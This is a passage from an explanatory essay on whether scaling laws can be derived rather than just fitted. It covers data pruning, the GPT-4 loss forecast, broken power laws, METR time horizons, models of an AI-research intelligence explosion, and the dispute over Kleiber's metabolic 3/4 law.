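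The exponential law also requires a perfect ranking of the examples. In practice, a partly trained student ranks them, and its boundary is tilted relative to the teacher's. With a tilt of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further gain, and with 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past the limit, the error follows a power law again.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that classify images. On three datasets, the error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger collections more heavily. On photographs of house numbers, the power law returned when the network that ranked the images had trained for only 4 passes through the data, but not when it had trained for 40. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most rankings did poorly, and the best ones needed about 80% of the images to match training on all of them.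 These tests don't cover language models, but they confirm a prediction that could not have come from a fit to random samples: a good enough rule for choosing the data would change the form of the power law.

### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

Fits without a derivation have made good forecasts. The best-known is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the fit to predict the model's final loss on a set of OpenAI's internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

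This was an extrapolation over a factor of 10,000. By the error formula, an exponent wrong by 0.025 would have put the prediction off by about a quarter of the reducible loss. The assumption that nothing changes was unusually safe, because OpenAI used the same training method at every size and could tune it so that small runs predicted large ones. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the report does not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute. A company is also more likely to publish a forecast that succeeded than one that failed.

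OpenAI's second forecast was of GPT-4's performance on a test of programming ability. OpenAI assumed that the average negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law in compute, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was good on most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI adds that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one task, for example, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

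### Broken power laws

A forecast of this kind fails if the curve bends between the last measured run and the target. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such bends. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the slope on a log-log plot is −c₀, ignoring the floor a. When x is far above d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds a bracket with three more constants. With enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence for the formula. Caballero and colleagues therefore judged it by its predictions for larger models and datasets that they had left out of the fit.

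On a collection of published results, the formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones in 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. Most of these tasks are scored by error rate. For language model loss, the main improvement came from adding a floor to a pure power law, which cut the extrapolation error by a factor of 10 to 22 at each of five model sizes. Adding a break as well changed the error much less, and increased it at one size.

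The formula cannot predict a sharp break from points well below it. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415. For a sharp break with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, the bracket changes y by only 0.01% at half the break point, far less than the scatter between training runs. The break is more gradual when f = 1, and the bracket already changes y by a third there, which makes the coming break easy to see.

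*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several resources at once, such as parameters, data and training steps. It compares the full formula with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves equally closely, given enough breaks. The full formula still extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. It differs from the simplified versions in its built-in constraints. For example, when every resource but one is unlimited, the best achievable loss depends only on the limited one.

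This is the Bayesian argument in practice, since forms that can fit the same points made different forecasts because their designers had assumed different things. The designers took most of their assumptions from observed curves rather than deriving them from first principles, but the assumptions did improve the predictions. On the loss data behind the Chinchilla paper, the extrapolation error was 0.4% for the full formula and 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. Predicting what lies beyond a sharp break still requires measurements close to it.

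### Benchmark scores and their ceilings

Curves fitted to benchmark scores have to level off at or below 100%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of thousands of open models on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, they estimated a "capability boundary" that 98% of models score below. For 10^24 operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

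Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models should lie above the boundary, so an error of 2 points can mean twice as many models above it as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curves had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant score that ignored compute.

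The boundary for mathematics kept moving up because later models scored higher at the same compute. The tests also covered only compute levels found in both periods, so they show how stable the boundaries were over several months, but not whether the curves hold for larger models.

Since 2025, researchers have also fitted saturating curves to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces its successes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the success rate R after an amount of compute C by

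R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Rearranging the formula gives

(R − R₀)/(A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

so the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still possible is a power law in compute. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours to predict the second half, and the prediction was close. In the terms of the error formula, that is a short distance, with k = 0.3.

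Points from early in a run don't determine the ceiling. When C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

With B = 1, doubling both A − R₀ and C_mid leaves this early curve unchanged. The ceiling therefore can't be measured until the curve has started to bend, and any earlier estimate of it comes from the choice of formula.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon has no built-in ceiling. In its original report, which covered 170 tasks, METR found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, with an R² of 0.98.

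The horizon H is thus an exponential function of time, but it can also be a power law in compute. Suppose that H doubles every T_H months and training compute C doubles every T_C months. Then

H = H₀·2^(t/T_H) and C = C₀·2^(t/T_C)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives

H = H₀·(C/C₀)^(T_C/T_H)

If compute doubled every six months, for example, a seven-month doubling of the horizon would correspond to an exponent of 6/7, or 0.86.

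This exponent describes the effect of compute only if nothing else improved, but developers also found better training methods, which have the same effect as additional compute. If these improvements double the value of each operation every 12 months, effective compute doubles every four months and the exponent is 4/7, or 0.57. Compute and methods both grew exponentially over time, so both exponents fit the same horizons exactly, and no regression on release dates can separate the effect of compute from that of methods.

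The two versions lead to different forecasts if compute stops growing. The first implies that the horizon would stop growing too, while the second implies that it would keep doubling, but every 21 months. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models with old methods at new scales and with new methods at old scales. The mathematics boundary in Zhang and colleagues' study has the same confounding factor, since scores there rose without any increase in pre-training compute.

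### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had also considered a sigmoid but estimated that the inflection point was far in the future.

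The difference may come partly from the error measure. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimized the error in its logarithm. An error of 10% is 20 minutes for a model with a horizon of 200 minutes, but only 24 seconds for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes, so the sigmoid depends mostly on the few latest models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its curve to minimize squared error in the horizon. Ge and colleagues also acknowledged that the comparison used only the models included in the fit.

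A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had estimated horizons of one and a half to two hours for models released around June 2025, so the fitted ceiling must be about three to four hours. METR has since changed its tasks, which makes later models hard to compare with that ceiling directly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 137 to 214 minutes. If the ceiling rises in proportion, it becomes roughly five to six hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, would still be below it, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeds it with a horizon of about 12 hours.

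Opus 4.6 contradicted the slowdown predicted by the sigmoid, but it also showed that the original exponential's seven-month doubling time was too long. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 390 minutes six months later, while Opus 4.6 reached 719. A four-month doubling time gives about 600 minutes, and the 89-day doubling time that METR reported for the period since 2024 gives about 880.

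Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which the early 2026 results test less directly. In it, the horizon depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning (the ability, added by further training, to work through a problem in steps). They estimated the inflection at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026, this model gives nearly the same forecast as METR's original exponential, so it was also too low for Opus 4.6, but its main prediction is a plateau after July 2026.

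Ge and colleagues supported their argument with a theorem about products of evenly spaced sigmoids. Before any sigmoid reaches its inflection, all of them contribute to exponential growth. Each one that levels off lowers the growth rate, and after the last inflection the product levels off too. In this simplified version the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time became shorter after 2024. In the fitted version growth can accelerate, because reasoning is included only for the models that have it. Any new technique could start another period of growth in the same way. Ge and colleagues concede that the data cannot rule this out, and they present their work as a challenge to confident forecasts of exponential growth rather than as a forecast of their own.

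METR's measurements can't yet show whether a plateau has begun. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With these tasks, it would be hard to tell a horizon that levels off at 20 hours from one that keeps doubling. The measured range is therefore limited in horizon length as well as in time, and testing for the later plateau requires longer tasks.

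Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to the first sigmoid, notes that the next model released after the analysis contradicted the curve. The essay accepts that all exponential growth ends, but objects to assuming that it ends at the moment of the analysis. It cites official forecasts that for years predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, and others that predicted the same for the fall in birth rates. These cases were chosen because the forecasters were wrong. The essay also includes a case where growth did level off, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

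For a process that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, according to which a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age t continues for at least another s years is

t/(t + s)

This depends only on the ratio of s to t, so it is itself scale-invariant and assumes no characteristic lifetime. It gives a trend that began in 2019 an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The result is sensitive to the starting date. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a new trend, the chance of it ending within two years rises to 50%.

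## Can the returns to AI research be derived as a power law?

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so future progress may depend on how much each improvement speeds up the next one. Economists usually describe such feedback with a power law. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of training methods, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ

Dividing by A^φ and integrating from A = 1 at t = 0 gives

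A(t) = (1 + (1 − φ)·t)^(1/(1−φ))

or A = e^t if φ is exactly 1.

| t | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 57.7 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, equals A^(φ−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1. With φ = 1.1, the expression in the bracket reaches zero at t = 10, so A becomes infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

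At t = 1 the technology has nearly tripled, but the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only about 10%. This is another case of forms that agree inside the measured range. Real measurements are much too imprecise to detect a 10% difference. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) cite Epoch's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to an improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold per year.

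### The origin of the power form

The equation comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent of A is then below 1, so growth slows if the number of researchers is fixed. In Jones's account, technology has grown steadily because the number of researchers has also grown.

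If AI systems do the research, L depends on A. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A and

φ = 1 + λ − β

Growth then runs away if λ is larger than β. One can estimate the ratio λ/β from research by humans. When technology grows at a steady rate g_A and the number of researchers at a rate g_L, Jones's equation requires λ·g_L = β·g_A, and therefore

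r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

The return to research, r, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Before research is automated, researchers could use r to predict whether automating it would lead to runaway progress, but only if λ and β keep their values when research effort becomes far larger than it has ever been.

Eth and Davidson defend the power-law form partly on empirical grounds. They note that costs in many industries have fallen as a power of cumulative production, and that research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, at different rates. The second observation is weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over time are related by a power law, as with METR's time horizons and compute.

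Eth and Davidson also give a theoretical reason for their formula. Suppose a field has many independent problems whose difficulty is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in total effort then solves about the same number of new problems. Efficiency is a power of effort if each solution multiplies efficiency by the same factor, but grows as the logarithm of effort if each solution adds a fixed amount. The even spread is itself a scale-free assumption, since no level of difficulty is special. They think their formula is more plausible than the main alternatives but concede that the pattern might be an artifact and that an error on this point could overturn their analysis. The 2010 essay's straight line on a log-log plot rested on a similar assumption.

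### Research as a search

The nearest thing to a derivation treats research as a random search. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum modeled research as a series of draws from a distribution of possible techniques, in which only the best technique found so far matters. Suppose that the share of techniques better than x is x^(−θ), which is called a Pareto tail. The chance that none of n draws is better than x is

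(1 − x^(−θ))^n ≈ e^(−n·x^(−θ))

Substituting x = z·n^(1/θ) turns the right side into e^(−z^(−θ)), which does not depend on n, so the best technique improves as n^(1/θ). If the share of techniques better than x is instead e^(−x), the best of n draws grows as ln n. If quality has an upper limit, the best draw levels off at that limit. The table shows the median quality of the best draw.

| Draws | Pareto tail, θ = 2 | Exponential tail | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
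|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 7.3 | 0.9993 |
| 100,000 | 380 | 11.9 | 0.999993 |

This model also yields Jones's equation. The number of draws n rises at the rate L, so differentiating A = n^(1/θ) gives

dA/dt = (1/θ)·L·A^(1−θ)

This is Jones's law with λ = 1 and β = θ. Ideas get harder to find because a better record is harder to beat. If AI systems do the research and L is proportional to A, then φ = 2 − θ, and growth runs away only if θ is below 1. A Pareto distribution with such a small θ has an infinite average, so runaway growth would require extraordinarily large rewards from the search. With an exponential tail, the same feedback gives dA/dt = A·e^(−A), and A grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time.

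The power law for technology thus comes from a power law in the distribution of ideas. Conversely, the best of n independent draws grows as n^(1/θ), apart from slowly varying factors, only if the distribution has a Pareto tail. Jones later avoided this requirement in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) by letting researchers combine ingredients, so that N ingredients offer 2^N possible recipes. If researchers can evaluate all of them and recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows as ln(2^N), which is proportional to N. This gives a power law without a Pareto tail, but the number of evaluated recipes must grow exponentially with the number of ingredients.

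John Muth had applied similar reasoning to factories in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) to explain why production costs often fall as a power of cumulative output. If the share of methods cheaper than c is proportional to c^k when c is small, the lowest cost after n trials falls as n^(−1/k). If costs cannot fall below c₀, the same argument applies to the excess over c₀, which gives a power law plus a constant. The premise can then be quite mild, since a finite, nonzero density of methods near c₀ means that k equals 1 and the excess cost falls as 1/n.

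Testing the search theory for AI would require measuring how the gains from individual ideas are distributed. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that single improvements made after the main training stage are often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold. These gains vary widely, but successful ideas that researchers chose to publish are not a random sample, and there are too few large gains to distinguish a Pareto tail from a thinner one.

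### Estimates of the return to software research

Existing estimates of r use growth rates instead of the distribution of ideas. They concern software, meaning everything that improves AI except more compute, including algorithms and data. In a report published by the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate r with an AI researcher that at first writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

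Most of their estimates for real fields come from Epoch, which measured research effort in computer vision by the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

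Eth and Davidson trust the last figure least. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They consider computer vision the most relevant field. After allowing for gains in capability and for improvements made after the main training stage, they put r between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers have historically had more compute for experiments every year, and they were asking what would happen if compute stopped growing.

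Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made these adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training stage | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new hardware scales with easy discoveries | 1.7 |
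| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, is a compromise between machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With a factor of 1.7, the same steps give an r of about 1.0, on the border between slowing and runaway growth. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and give a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first.

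Their median values imply that φ is about 1.05, but they do not expect that exponent to last. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They say the distance to the ceiling involves "a fair amount of guesswork". With the median values, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings. They estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would.

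### The time per improvement cycle

Toby Ord objects to the power form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls it "natural and convenient" but only one choice among many. For a general law dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

taken from the starting level to infinity. If f is a power of A, this time is finite whenever the exponent is above 1, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But if f(A) = A·ln A, the integral is infinite. A then grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord suggests that such a law could arise if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. He concedes that laws of this kind occupy a narrow zone.

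His stronger objection concerns time. An AI system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can contribute, so improvement comes in steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every cycle takes the same time, only finitely many cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity is possible, however fast f grows. For example, with f(A) = A^1.1 and one cycle per unit of time, A is about 7,900 at t = 10, where the continuous equation gives infinity. That is still far above the 1,024 that the same steps give for φ = 1.

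Ord proves that a singularity requires the cycle times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to infinity. Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink too slowly because their sum is infinite, but with cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, even adding 1 to A in each cycle produces a singularity. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many are complete after four years.

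Eth and Davidson had already argued that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could make training three times faster and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If each training run were somewhat faster than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year was 57% in this version and 56% without the change.

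Ord answers that training time would reach some minimum. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the main training stage takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. If each cycle improved A by a fixed percentage, growth would accelerate while cycles got shorter. Once cycles reached their minimum length, growth would continue as a faster exponential and eventually level off. Ord's argument weakens the case for infinite growth more than it weakens Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which already has a ceiling and covers a limited period. Ord also warns that a tenfold speedup of AI research could be dangerous even without further acceleration.

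His argument also implies that estimates of r can't confirm a singularity, because whether A reaches infinity depends on f over its whole range. An exponent above 1 measured over a finite range is only evidence for one. Replacing A with its logarithm changes the shape of the curve but not whether it has a singularity. However, some measures of capability can become infinite harmlessly. For example, the average time between a system's errors is infinite when it makes none, but this just means its accuracy is 100%.

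### The strength of the feedback

One can also ask whether AI progress is accelerating itself now, without assuming a power law for the future. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led by a METR researcher, use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. In a power law the elasticity is the exponent and never changes. Cunningham and colleagues allow it to change and derive a condition for acceleration with compute held fixed:

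(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They infer the effect of efficiency on capability from how the Epoch Capabilities Index changes with training compute. The index rises about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). The condition is then met if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

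Data on this effect are scarce. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, the benefit of AI to software engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

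The result is sensitive to the return to research. Epoch estimated a return of 1.4 for computer vision, which would make the threshold 11% per point. A return of 1.8, which is within Epoch's range, would lower the threshold to 9%. The return could also be lower than 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes.

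The calculation also assumes that better algorithms improve capability in the same way as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales than at small ones. As an extreme case, they consider C = min(A, T)·T, where C is capability and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T.

Even if the condition is met, acceleration may not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that initially use half the compute each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. It finds that the feedback can become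 self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

Compute for experiments could be another bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden assume that research input is proportional to the square root of labor times compute, so 100 times as much AI labor gives 10 times the input even if compute stays fixed. If every experiment instead needed labor and compute in fixed proportions, additional labor would soon be useless, and the exponent of A would fall. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labor can replace compute, using 2014–2024 data from four AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

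Two of the joint paper's authors, both at METR, call its calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute to measure directly how well one replaces the other. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

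## What would a derivation need to show?

A theory can produce a power law and still give little reason to trust that law outside the measured range. To support an extrapolation, a derivation should meet the first five requirements below, and also the sixth if the claim is about capability.

1. Testable premises: researchers can check the assumptions without using the law itself.
2. No rival forms: the proof rules out logarithms, broken power laws and other curves that look similar over the measured range.
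3. A computed exponent: its value follows from the premises alone or from quantities that researchers measured separately.
4. A stated range: the theory gives the condition under which the law fails.
5. A new prediction: the theory correctly predicts something that its authors did not use in building it.
6. A link to capability: a tested relation connects loss to what a system can do.

Taylor's theory of the blast wave meets the first five requirements on the list, so they are not too strict. Physicists had tested its premises, the equations of gas motion, in other ways, and these equations allow only one exponent for a sudden release of energy at a point. Taylor also calculated where the theory stops being accurate, and he developed the theory four years before the explosion that confirmed it.

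Biology offers a less successful example, in which the derivation came after the fit.

### Kleiber's law

Basal metabolic rate is the power an animal uses at rest. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared this rate in 13 kinds of mammal and concluded that it grows as the 3/4 power of body mass. An older argument gave 2/3, because a resting animal loses heat mainly through its skin, and if animals of all sizes have the same shape, their surface area grows as the 2/3 power of their volume. From a 20-gram mouse to a 3-tonne elephant, metabolic rate increases by a factor of about 7,600 under the 3/4 law and about 2,800 under the 2/3 law.

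According to *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, the exponent was originally rounded to 3/4, partly to make slide-rule calculations easier.

Some of the later support for the 3/4 law cannot test it, because that support relied on earlier fits. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001) found that 32 data points in Samuel Brody's 1945 collection of 67 mammals were artificial, and that Brody had calculated most of them from equations fitted earlier. In 1960, Axel Hemmingsen did not calculate the best fit to his data for 15 mammals. He drew a line with a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had established that value.

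Larger datasets gave exponents other than 3/4. *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass^2/3* (White and Seymour, 2003) corrected for body temperature, digestion and shared ancestry, and found no support for 3/4. Their *Allometric scaling of mammalian metabolism* (2005) showed that the exponent depends on the rules for selecting the data. *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, 2010) estimated how the slope changes with body mass, rather than assuming a single exponent.

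| Animals | Analysis | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kleiber's 13 mammals | Dodds and colleagues | 0.738 |
| 391 mammals | Dodds and colleagues | 0.710 |
| The 357 of these up to 10 kg | Dodds and colleagues | 0.668 |
| The 34 heavier ones | Dodds and colleagues | 0.877 |
| 398 birds | Dodds and colleagues | 0.664 |
| 619 mammals | White and Seymour, 2003 | about 2/3 |
| Mammals, three selection rules | White and Seymour, 2005 | 0.675, 0.686, 0.712 |
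| 447 mammals | Kolokotrones and colleagues | 0.57, rising to 0.87 |

Savage and colleagues (2004) defended 3/4 in their own reanalysis, but several later groups concluded that neither fraction was right.

The changing slope explains much of this dispute. A straight line fitted to a curve has roughly the curve's slope at the middle of the data, so datasets with few large mammals give about 2/3 and datasets with many give about 3/4. The curve is easy to miss because in the full set of 636 species, a straight line on a log-log plot accounts for 95.8% of the variation, and adding a quadratic term raises this only to 96.1%.

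### The exponent from blood vessels

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from the geometry of the networks that supply an animal's cells. In a mammal, the network begins with the aorta, and each vessel splits into n smaller ones, down to the capillaries. A simplified version of the argument has five steps.

1. Capillaries are the same size in every mammal, so the metabolic rate B is proportional to the number of capillaries, N_c.
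2. The network has to reach the whole body. This requires vessel length to shrink by a factor of n^(1/3) at each split.
3. In the larger vessels, the total cross-section stays the same at each split, because otherwise part of each pulse would bounce back toward the heart. The cross-section of a single vessel therefore shrinks by a factor of n.
4. Going back from a capillary to the aorta, length grows by a factor of N_c^(1/3) and cross-section by a factor of N_c. The volume of the aorta is then proportional to N_c^(4/3). The other large vessels form a geometric series, which multiplies this volume by a nearly constant factor.
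5. Blood makes up a fixed share of body mass M. Hence M is proportional to B^(4/3), and B to M^(3/4).

An animal with eight times as many capillaries therefore needs 16 times as much blood and weighs 16 times as much.

This derivation does well on the first requirement, because anatomists can examine blood vessels without measuring metabolism. It also predicts other quantities, such as the radius of the aorta, which should grow as M^(3/8).

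The proof was weaker than it looked. West, Brown and Enquist had presented the geometry as a consequence of minimizing the energy needed to pump blood. Dodds and colleagues found that this minimization does not force every vessel to split into the same number of branches. For steady flow, it gives an exponent of 1, not 3/4. For pulsing flow, the equations require blood vessels with walls of negative thickness, and a reasonable correction gives 6/7. Getting 3/4 requires dropping the minimization and assuming the geometry. Dodds and colleagues also questioned the first step, because not all capillaries are active in a resting animal.

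When other critics called the model mathematically incorrect, Brown, West and Enquist (2005) replied that these critics had misread the paper and made serious mistakes of their own. In *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) considered many of the criticisms misguided and defended the general idea of explaining metabolism by supply networks, but agreed that the claim about equal branching was wrong.

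They also worked out the range, which the original derivation had treated only roughly. The exponent is exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. In the smallest vessels, the total cross-section increases at each split, which slows the blood enough for oxygen to pass into the tissue. Each level of small vessels then holds about the same volume of blood. This adds a term proportional to the number of capillaries:

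M = c₀·B + c₁·B^(4/3)

In a small animal the first term matters more, and the exponent is closer to 1. The exponent falls toward 3/4 as animals get larger. A straight line fitted to this curve over the real range of mammal sizes would have a slope of 0.81.

The data curve the other way, with an exponent that rises with body mass. The model had matched the fitted exponent but got the direction of this change wrong. The direction was a much better test because nobody had used it to build the model.

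Kolokotrones and colleagues then looked for changes that would make the model fit the data. The original model places the transition from large to small vessels a fixed number of splits before the capillaries. If it instead happens a fixed fraction of the way from the heart to the capillaries, the model fits nearly as well as the quadratic curve. This correction may be right, but it was chosen to fit the curve, so the curve can't also be evidence for it. The evidence would have to come from vessels in animals of different sizes, and Savage, Deeds and Fontana write that the transition is hard to locate.

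Biologists also extended Kleiber's law in a way that resembles the step from loss to capability. They used the 3/4 law to explain growth rates, lifespans and ecosystem dynamics, and each extension needed its own evidence. In 2009, Sieg and colleagues concluded that the evidence for this broader theory had shrunk to the relation its mechanism was mainly designed to explain, between body mass and basal metabolism in vertebrates.

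### Why a matching exponent is weak evidence

If two theories predict the same exponent, measuring it gives no reason to prefer either. Many theories try to explain how metabolic rate scales with mass. *An explanation of the relationship between mass, metabolic rate and characteristic length* lists theories based on heat loss, which give 2/3; theories based on supply networks, which allow anything from 2/3 to 3/4; and a theory of competing surface and volume limits, which allows anything from 2/3 to 1. Others start from the metabolism of different tissues or from thermodynamics. Almost any exponent in the table above would match at least one of these theories.

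Such theories also tend to produce simple fractions, so a rough match is likely. Every number from 0.5 to 0.88 is within 0.05 of 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 or 5/6.

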